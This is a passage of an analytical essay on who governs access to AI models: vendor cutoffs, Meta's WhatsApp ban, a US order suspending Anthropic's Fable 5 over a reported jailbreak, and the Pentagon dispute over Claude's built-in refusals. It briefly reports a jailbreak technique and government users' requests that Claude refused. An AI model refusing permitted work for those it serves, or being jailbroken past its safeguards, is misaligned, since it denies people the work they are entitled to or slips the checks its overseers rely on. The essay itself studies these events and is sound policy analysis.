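OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. It also said it had a greater responsibility to prevent misuse of Astra, its more capable upcoming model.

Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, complained that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). But he also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Truell had reason to reassure customers, but even if the true share was a few times higher, Cursor would have kept most of its business.

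Cursor's users also had options. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) listed three: connect their own OpenAI account, install OpenAI's coding extension inside Cursor, or switch to another model, such as Claude. Connecting their own account meant paying OpenAI separately, and it would not work with autocomplete or cloud agents. Developers who relied on those features would have noticed the difference but could have kept working.

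The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement. Cursor, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build, gained the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said the deal included stronger protections on how SpaceX could use OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company has explained these protections in any detail, and Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) noted that they had not disclosed the financial terms either. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI had solved the problem it gave in August as its reason for the cutoff.

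Clubic repeats TechCrunch's speculation that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX may have hoped to rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Nobody has confirmed this. If the speculation is right, each company controlled something the other wanted, so both had bargaining leverage and neither ruled the other. Cursor's users had the least say. OpenAI acknowledged that its decision affected them most, but they were not parties to the contract or the talks.

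### Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership

Anthropic's September 2025 ban on companies with majority owners in unsupported countries looks more like legislation. It applied to a class of companies, most of which Anthropic had probably never dealt with, and it counted indirect ownership. If a firm in Shenzhen owned 60% of a software company in Singapore, the Singapore company would lose access to Claude unless it changed its owners, even if all its staff, servers and customers were in Singapore.

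The rule took effect immediately. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude to train competing models. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the policy would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Its willingness to lose that revenue suggests that it took its argument seriously, since a firm that only wanted to exploit its customers would have kept them.

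An honest subsidiary had little chance of getting an exception. It could write to Anthropic, but no regulator had a duty to hear its case, and a court would probably have let Anthropic choose its customers. It could still use other suppliers, since apparently no other large American developer had announced the same rule at the time, and the Chinese developer Zhipu quickly offered Claude's users free credits to move to its model. Some users who switched may have got worse code for a while.

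That would change if the other leading developers adopted the same rule. Each company would still decide independently about its own customers, but a Singapore subsidiary would lose access to every leading American model. Whether Anthropic's rule amounts to authority therefore depends partly on what OpenAI and Google do.

### Meta's ban on rival assistants

Meta's WhatsApp ban took effect in January 2026, about three months after the company announced it. The ban covered companies whose main product on WhatsApp was a general-purpose assistant. An airline could still use an AI chatbot to answer questions about lost luggage. Meta's own assistant stayed on WhatsApp, so Meta was writing rules for a market in which it also competed, much as Pasquale had said Amazon did.

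Meta argued that the chatbots put technical pressure on its systems, and that the fees it later introduced had restored meaningful access. The Commission rejected both arguments, according to MLex.

The whole case depends on whether exit is possible, and Meta argued that rivals had other routes to their users. This argument was fairly good in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI had a popular app and a famous name and could ask its WhatsApp users to move. Moving users was harder for a small start-up whose customers knew its assistant only as a contact on their phones. Those customers would not leave WhatsApp while their families were still on it, and many would presumably use Meta AI instead of installing another app. Terms that merely inconvenienced OpenAI could therefore put a competitor with five employees out of business.

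The Commission treated the matter as urgent. Its competition chief said companies risked having to leave the market, ABC News reported. The June order gave Meta five days to comply, according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days* (Stan, 2026), and the possible fine was up to 10% of annual revenue. Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that the European companies that pay for its business service would be subsidising OpenAI. Meta has a point that OpenAI hardly needs free access, but the order restored the terms Meta itself had offered before the ban, so they are hard to describe as a new subsidy.

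A start-up with only enough money for four months would have failed before the order came. A start-up in Kenya would have gained nothing from the order, because the Commission can protect competition only in Europe. Meta can apply its terms wherever people use WhatsApp, but each authority that objects can correct them only in its own territory. This mismatch is the best evidence in any of these cases for Lehdonvirta's point about borders.

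### Microsoft, an Israeli unit and a prosecutor's email

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

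Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's defence ministry. He said the company had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report in its own business records, without reading the customer's content. So Microsoft could enforce a rule about surveillance with the kind of information that compute providers already keep. But it had not done so earlier, and in May it had announced that a previous review found no evidence of misuse.

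Remarkably, a company told an army what it could not do and enforced the decision. But the army did not depend heavily on Microsoft. According to the Guardian's sources, Unit 8200 had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of a Dutch data centre within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted, and planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft withdrew its services, but there is no sign that this stopped the surveillance.

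Microsoft was also involved in a dispute over the International Criminal Court. President Trump ordered sanctions against the court in February 2025, after it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. The US government then put the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for American companies to provide him most services. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

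Microsoft disputes part of this. It says that it never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Its statement leaves unclear who disconnected Khan. Microsoft may have closed the account, or the court may have removed him itself to protect everyone else's service. Either way, he lost his account after the US government made it risky to serve him.

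Khan got a new mailbox fairly easily, but the court seems to have concluded that it was too dependent on an American supplier. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source alternative.

### Who made the decision

The dispute over Khan's email is poor evidence that Microsoft governs anyone. Even if a Microsoft employee closed the account, the US government made the rule and set the penalty for ignoring it. To appeal, Khan would have had to persuade the US Treasury or an American court to lift the sanctions, because Microsoft could not lift them.

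The companies made the other five decisions themselves, as far as the public record shows, but all of them were under outside pressure. Microsoft faced employee protests and unfavourable newspaper stories when it cut off Unit 8200. Anthropic's ownership rule went beyond what US law required, but it followed the same logic as the American chip controls, which also treat a subsidiary according to where its parent is headquartered. A company that shares its government's aims may voluntarily impose a restriction that the government would otherwise have to order. The effect on the customer is the same, but the company can reverse a restriction it chose itself.

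OpenAI and Meta had more obvious commercial reasons. OpenAI's stated concern about misuse of Astra may well have been sincere, but Cursor's new owner also sells a competing model. So in most of the clearest cases of companies acting alone, a gatekeeper shut out a competitor or a competitor's new acquisition. This looks more like the behaviour of a firm than of a government, although governments have often favoured their own businesses too.

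### Whether contract terms are a kind of government

Many lawyers and economists would say that these are disputes about contracts. On their view, a company that withdraws a service is not governing its customer, just as a landlord does not govern a tenant who moves out when the lease ends. They can point to important practical differences between companies and governments.

Companies cannot use force as states can. OpenAI can close a user's account, but it cannot arrest the user or seize their property. A state can fine a company or jail its managers. It can also punish a company for the terms it sets, as Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon showed.

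Companies also depend on courts. OpenAI's complaint about Musk's companies relied on an admission made in testimony under oath, and OpenAI has no power to put anyone under oath. Meta needs judges to overturn the Commission's order. A government that needed permission from someone else's court to keep its laws would have little power to govern.

Finally, companies have competitors. Cursor and Windsurf could offer Claude, Gemini or GPT models, so a supplier that treats its customers badly may lose them to the others. People who dislike their country's tax law can seldom move to another country as quickly as a customer can change suppliers.

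The usual reply is that an organization can have authority over one activity without the other attributes of a state. World Athletics, for example, has no army, no territory and no power to tax, yet it can ban a sprinter from every major competition. She can't join a rival federation and run in the Olympics. She can escape the federation's authority only by giving up a sport she may have trained in since childhood.

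The reply also weakens the point about courts. A company that sells on credit needs a court to recover the debt, but one that supplies a model over the internet can cut off access itself, leaving the customer to go to court. Microsoft disabled Unit 8200's services without going to court. Courts can still order a company to restore a service, but the customer goes without it until they do.

But the reply is weaker against the objection about rivals. World Athletics has authority over sprinters because they cannot compete at that level anywhere else. If three federations each held an Olympics, a ban from one would matter little. So a defender of functional sovereignty can dismiss the objections about force and territory as irrelevant, but must still show in each case that people could not go elsewhere.

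The word "sovereignty" is also too strong, because Meta's authority over chatbots on WhatsApp was not supreme if the Commission could cancel it with five days' notice. The comparison of platforms to states also relies partly on a narrow view of what states do. LSE observes that the comparison draws its strength from Lehdonvirta's largely economic description of statecraft, as processing information and helping people trade on a large scale. Platforms do that work well, but they don't run schools or defend borders, and nobody can vote them out. The term "functional authority" would keep the useful part of Pasquale's idea without claiming so much.

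### Which cases pass the four-question test

The table applies the four questions to each decision, which must meet all four conditions to count as unilateral authority.

| Decision | Who had to comply | What they stood to lose | Could they leave? | Could anyone overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Windsurf | Windsurf, though it had no order it could obey | Most direct access to Claude | Yes, with disruption | Nobody within five days |
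| Anthropic's ownership rule | Companies with majority Chinese owners | Claude | Mostly yes, in 2025 | Probably nobody |
| OpenAI and Cursor | SpaceX | OpenAI's models in Cursor | Yes | Perhaps a court, but the parties settled |
| Meta and WhatsApp | Developers of rival assistants | Their users on WhatsApp | OpenAI could; some start-ups could not | Yes, in Europe, after nearly five months |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | An Israeli military unit | Some cloud storage and AI services | Yes, within days | Apparently nobody did |
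| The prosecutor's email | A sanctioned official | His email account | Yes | The US government |

Only Meta's ban passes, and only for some developers and for a limited time. A European start-up that depended on WhatsApp was under Meta's unilateral authority from 15 January 2026 until the Commission's order in June. A similar start-up would have been under Meta's authority for longer in a country where no public body was able or willing to act. This fits the earlier point about networks, since WhatsApp was the only service in the table that was valuable mainly because of the other people on it.

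Anthropic's ownership rule comes next. It passes every test except the one about leaving, and it would pass that one too if enough competitors copied the rule. The Windsurf and Cursor decisions fail mainly because the coding tools had other models to offer. Unit 8200 could leave so quickly that Microsoft's rule hardly bound it, and in the prosecutor's case the authority belonged to the US government.

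Six decisions are a small sample, and all six made the news. Windsurf, SpaceX and the Israeli army could all get a journalist's attention, and organisations like these also tend to have lawyers, money and a second supplier. A two-person company in Manila may have none of these, and few people will hear about it if a developer suspends its account. The public record therefore probably makes leaving a developer look easier than it is for most customers.

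The sample also contains no case of a cloud company cutting off an AI developer's compute. The case of Parler, a social network, gives some idea of what could happen. Amazon closed Parler's account about a day after telling it, and Parler needed about a month to get back online. Parler was able to appeal to a court, but after a hearing, a judge refused within two weeks to restore the account. An AI developer that needed thousands of scarce chips might take longer to find a new host.

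These cases also do not show how often customers comply without being cut off. Hale's definition of government included the threat of a penalty as well as the penalty itself. A start-up might drop a planned feature because its model supplier might object, or turn down an investor from Shanghai to keep its access to Claude. It would then be following the supplier's rule, and people outside the company may never find out.

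## The view that states keep the last word

The International Criminal Court's prosecutor lost his email account because of a rule set by the US government. Some scholars and officials think most private power over technology depends on governments in this way. In their view, a company can govern its customers only as long as its own government lets it, and a government that wants to take over need only give orders to a few executives.

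### Power over the centre of a network

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how a government can use private companies to reach people far outside its territory. Firms build international networks to save money, and traffic tends to gather at a few hubs because new users join where most people already are and one large exchange is often cheaper to run than many small ones. A government with legal power over the company at a hub can make it hand over information about everyone who passes through. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. The government can also make the company turn people away, which makes the hub a chokepoint, a point that many must pass through and that its controller can close.

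SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by banks, is the usual example. It carries the messages banks send each other to move money, for almost 30 million transactions a day according to NSI's *Weaponized Interdependence*, a summary of a talk by Newman. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed records from a SWIFT data centre in Virginia and searched them for payments to terrorists. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with EU sanctions, which the US had pressed for. In 2018 the US left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its own sanctions. European governments objected, and France's finance minister said the US was not the "economic policeman of the planet", but SWIFT still suspended several Iranian banks.

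American officials could not give orders to a bank in Tehran, but they could put pressure on SWIFT, which had property in the US and is owned by banks that need access to dollars. The sanctions therefore had effects around the world, although the US enforced them only against people and property within its reach. Similarly, an order to an AI company in San Francisco can stop a model in Nairobi within hours, because the company's managers, offices and bank accounts are in the United States.

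To use its legal power over a hub, a state needs a law and an agency. Farrell and Newman thought in 2019 that the US could make internet companies hand over information but lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut other countries off. For AI, the US has such an institution in the Commerce Department, which was already running the chip controls when it extended them to rented computing power in November 2026.

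Most states have no hub to control. Kenya's government can ban an American model in Kenya, but it can't make the developer restore access to one. When the EU ordered Meta to readmit rival assistants to WhatsApp, its leverage came from Meta's wish to keep doing business in Europe, not from control of a hub. Farrell and Newman treat market size as a separate source of power. So the view that states keep the last word is true mainly of the United States and a few others.

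*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence more broadly, as a condition in which "an actor" can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Meta's ban on rival assistants seems to fit that definition too. Farrell and Newman concentrate on governments because a government can order the company at the hub to act, while the company has no such power over the government.

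According to Farrell and Newman, the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected other hubs to develop and countries to depend on each other, so a country that closed a hub would also hurt itself. Farrell and Newman answer that a rival hub can succeed only if many users move to it at once, and persuading them is slow and difficult. This answer is less convincing for AI models, since a hospital can change models without waiting for other hospitals. But having several hubs protects users only if the hubs are under different governments, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American.

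### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, and the final order was narrower than the draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Technology companies therefore seem to have had some say in how the government would review their models.

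The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives officials 60 days to set up a review with these steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts.
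3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to select those partners, who get the model early so that they can improve their defences.

A developer could work out for itself whether it had passed the 10^26 FLOP threshold in Biden's order, but with a classified test it has to ask officials. Testing what a model can do is probably a better guide to danger than counting the operations used to train it, and a secret threshold makes it harder to build a model that stays just below it. The newer order also lets officials share their assessments with developers. But outsiders can't check whether the NSA applies the same standard to every company.

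The order's limit on compulsory licensing is narrower than it may appear. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority to require a licence, but section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. These include the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the department used ten days later.

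The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out other weaknesses. Major developers could decline to take part, the review might be too short to find the risks, and federal systems holding sensitive details about models would attract hackers.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government directed it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers.

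Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown.

The order applied to people by nationality, which Anthropic presumably did not know for most of its users. A company can estimate a user's location from an internet address, but it can't tell an Indian engineer in Texas from an American colleague. Business customers are harder still, because a bank might know the citizenship of the employees who use its Claude-based software, but Anthropic sees only the bank's account. Anthropic said Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. If it had 200 million users and could guess nationality correctly 99.9% of the time, it would misclassify 200,000 of them. Serving any foreigner it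 mistook for an American could violate the directive, so the only safe choice that evening was to switch the models off.

Anthropic might have been able to keep serving Americans if it had had better identity checks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. If developers add these controls, the next such order may disrupt fewer people. But developers would then hold citizenship records for millions of users, and governments could use those records to exclude particular nationalities much more easily.

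Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government had wanted the general shutdown all along. It says officials knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models from everyone, and used export controls because they had no law for recalling a model. Transformer relays an Axios report in which an unnamed official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security agencies had strengthened their defences. This suggests that officials cared about more than foreign users, but it's one official's account and doesn't establish that they planned the shutdown from the start.

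### The alarm and Amazon's reported part

The government apparently feared a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public. It added that other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak, and that recalling models for flaws this narrow would stop nearly all new releases.

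Anthropic had reasons to play down the danger, and outsiders haven't seen the evidence it described. But it said before and after the launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government in the weeks before release. Officials may already have known that the safeguards were imperfect, and they haven't explained what changed between 9 June and 12 June.

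Transformer writes that a jailbreak report from Amazon "apparently" prompted the directive. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, rents it compute and sells Claude through its cloud marketplace, but it also develops rival models. If the report did prompt the directive, a compute provider set off the shutdown of a customer's product without closing the customer's account. But Transformer gives no evidence for the claim, and Anthropic's statement doesn't identify who shared the jailbreak with the government. Companies also routinely report security flaws, and reporting one is different from asking the government to recall the product. The evidence is too weak to show that Amazon used the government against a competitor.

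### From a shutdown to a list of customers

On 26 June Anthropic restored the models for some US organisations approved by the government. Approving organisations one by one was presumably easier than checking every user's nationality. The government later ended the controls. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also went to government-approved customers.

For those two weeks, the Commerce Department met all four conditions for unilateral authority over Anthropic. The company had to comply, it faced penalties if it refused, and it couldn't move to another country quickly. A court might eventually have overruled the department, but not before the models went offline. The department had weaker authority over Anthropic's users, because they could go back to an older Claude model or use GPT-5.5. But those alternatives were available only because the government had not restricted them. If it had sent OpenAI the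 same letter, switching between the two American developers would not have helped.

Officials have also been assembling the "trusted partner" programme described in the June order. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* says membership may be one of the "hottest tickets" in corporate America, because members get the most advanced models before the public does. The government has not published the list, and companies dispute how it works.

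The White House states in the June order that developers take part voluntarily, but the reporting about Fable 5 makes some people doubt this. Transformer concluded that the administration had in effect created a licensing regime, since it had shown that it could force a model off the market. In the subtitle of *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray described the order as a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications."

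But the dates don't support the claim that the government punished Anthropic for staying out of the programme. Officials had until 1 August to design it, so in June there was nothing to join. The case for calling the programme compulsory depends on what developers learned from the episode. A company that now receives a request for 30 days' early access knows that the government asked Anthropic to pause a launch, and that Anthropic had to withdraw the models three days after releasing them. It may well agree, even though the programme is voluntary in law, because refusing could lose it a lot of money.

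### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

By June, Anthropic was already suing the government over how the military could use Claude. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out most of the facts, which neither side disputed.

US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it demanded that Anthropic drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled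 kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. It's hard to see how both threats could have been justified, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that national security depended on it.

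At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. A caterer at an army base that used Claude to write its invoices would have had to give up either Claude or its work for the army.

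Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. They relied partly on a memo by his under secretary Emil Michael, who described Anthropic as increasingly hostile and warned that it could disable Claude during a war. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that they were "very close here". In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news reports said the NSA had begun to use it. The government evidently still wanted what Anthropic sold. This fits Keohane and Nye's expectation that dependence is mutual, although the government's dependence on Anthropic did not stop the designation.

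### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and on 9 March the company challenged each designation in a separate court. It won one case and lost the other.

| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
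| Who can be the source of a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Claim that the government retaliated for speech | The judge accepted it | The majority rejected it |
| Outcome | The judge struck down the designation and the wider bans | The court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon systems and contract work |

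Lin held that an American company openly insisting on contract terms was not an adversary planning sabotage. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company a chance to respond first. She said the Pentagon could buy AI from anyone it liked, but could not legally tell defence contractors whom to do business with in work unrelated to the military.

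D.C. Circuit Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao ruled for the Pentagon. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, they decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating the product, whatever Anthropic's motive. They thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its opinions.

The judges also differed on what Anthropic could do. Lin found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down, and that its limits on military use were purely contractual. The majority in Washington stressed that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it from doing things government users asked for. Katsas wrote that a defence system using Claude might therefore "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s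 Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Lin discussed one such episode, in which some requests from the Centers for Disease Control failed while it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

These findings are easier to reconcile than the rulings. Anthropic did not control the copies the Pentagon already held, but it had decided during training what Claude would tend to refuse, and it could decline to supply the next version. This gave the Pentagon some reason to worry, but it could test each model before using it, as it and its cloud providers already did. Lin noted that the government had not explained in its record why such testing would be insufficient.

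Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, thought Congress had passed the 2018 law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". Her worry seems justified. Anthropic's petition for a rehearing quotes the majority as reading "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Every company arranges how its own product works, and every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The limits would then come mostly from the requirement that a restriction pose a risk to national security, and courts usually leave that judgment to the government.

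On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its supporters include Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

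For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling forbids the broader boycott, but she reached her final judgment almost six months after Hegseth announced the boycott. The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and did not want judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's claim that the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business.

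### The case for elected governments over vendors

Many people who dislike how Hegseth treated Anthropic would still not want a software company deciding how their country fights. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who are accountable to the president and the public. The Trump-aligned think tank adds that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made much the same argument after the April ruling, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

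Michael's sworn declaration in the California case makes their concern more concrete. He said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If so, an officer in the middle of an operation might have to wait for a company executive to approve an exception. Amodei has said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But a usage policy can affect operations if it rules out something a commander wants to do.

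The argument is convincing when the government is deciding what to buy. The Pentagon shouldn't have to use a model whose limits it can't accept, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. But the argument is much less convincing as a reason to forbid a caterer to use Claude. Hegseth went beyond his role as a customer when he tried to take away the company's other customers.

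Elected government also includes Congress, which wrote both procurement laws and gave the secretary a specific power with conditions. A judge who stops a secretary from exceeding those conditions is enforcing a decision that elected representatives made. The demand for "all lawful uses" has a related weakness, because a new kind of surveillance made possible by AI may be lawful only because Congress hasn't yet voted on it. Anthropic's ban would have kept the question open until Congress voted, though its critics can fairly reply that nobody elected Anthropic to fill gaps in the law.

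In its statement about Fable 5, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. So the disagreement is mostly about how a government should use its power. In June the government gave no detailed reasons, announced no test that Fable 5 had failed, and acted after the model had reached the public.

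### The unpublished list

The trusted-partner programme has the same problem on a larger scale, because it could affect companies that have never had a dispute with the government. Suppose two regional hospital groups want early access to a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. One gets on the list and repairs its patient-record system before the model's general release. The other hears nothing and doesn't know whether it failed a security check, applied to the wrong office or annoyed someone in Washington. When the model comes out, it has to repair its systems while attackers look for the same flaws.

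The rejected group has little chance of overturning the decision. Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court, and most executive orders close with a similar section. The group might sue under the Constitution or another law, but it would first have to find out that officials had rejected it, and why.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public list would show foreign spies which organisations had the model, and detailed criteria could help a hostile company disguise itself. Somebody also has to choose who gets access first. Before the government took part, developers chose through access programmes such as Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, and a hospital had no right to appeal those decisions either.

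These reasons could justify hiding the names, but not hiding the general criteria or refusing to tell an applicant why it failed. Banks and defence contractors already go through security vetting under published rules. Secrecy also weakens the main argument for letting officials choose, which is that the public can hold them accountable. Voters can't judge whether a list favours the president's friends if they can't see who is on it or how officials chose them.

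The list gives the government unilateral authority only if developers are not really free to ignore it. If Anthropic or OpenAI can give the rejected hospital group early access anyway, the list is closer to a recommendation. If they refuse because they believe that granting access would bring another directive like the one in June, the group has to wait for the model's general release. Officials would then control early access to every covered American model, even though the order contains no licensing requirement.

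## The view that central control is needed for safety

Many people who object to a secret list of approved customers still want someone to have the power to stop a dangerous AI system before its developer finishes building it. They worry about models that could help design a pathogen or break into a power grid, and they doubt that competing companies will hold back voluntarily. They find it useful that a few organisations control most compute, because a regulator can work through those organisations.

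### Why compute is a practical place to regulate

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that compute is the easiest of these to regulate because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and made by few suppliers. The paper rated compute high on all four properties and did not rate any other input high on any of them.

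Large clusters are detectable because of their size. They fill buildings as big as several football fields, and Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting storage, networking or cooling. A company can't easily hide a project that needs building permits and that much electricity, though a government might by putting the data centre underground or inside a factory. An inspector who finds a data centre still can't tell from outside which models it trains.

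"Excludable" means that whoever has the chips can keep others from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold because anyone with a copy can make another for almost nothing. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

Officials can measure compute by counting chips and looking up how fast each one works, so they can set a threshold and check whether someone has crossed it. Talent is harder to measure because citation counts, for example, favour older researchers. Civil liberties also rightly limit how far a government can control what scientists work on.

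Very few companies can make advanced chips. In 2020 TSMC did about 90% of the contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips, and Samsung did the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML makes and which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs.

### From few suppliers to an enforceable rule

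Suppose a government wants to require a licence for every training run above a certain size. Thousands of organisations might attempt one, and the government can't inspect them all. But they all need advanced chips, and nearly all of those come from a handful of companies. The government can tell these companies to supply only data centres that check for a licence. The data centres will probably comply because they want the next generation of chips, and a developer they turn away can't find a new chipmaker, because nobody can build one quickly. The government can therefore enforce the rule with the cooperation of perhaps half a dozen firms, rather than with inspectors around the world.

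Central control of compute works only for a government with legal power over the suppliers, and less well for chips already in use. Each use of the controls gives excluded countries another reason to smuggle chips or develop their own. Sastry and colleagues list this problem under "diversion, evasion, circumvention, and decoupling".

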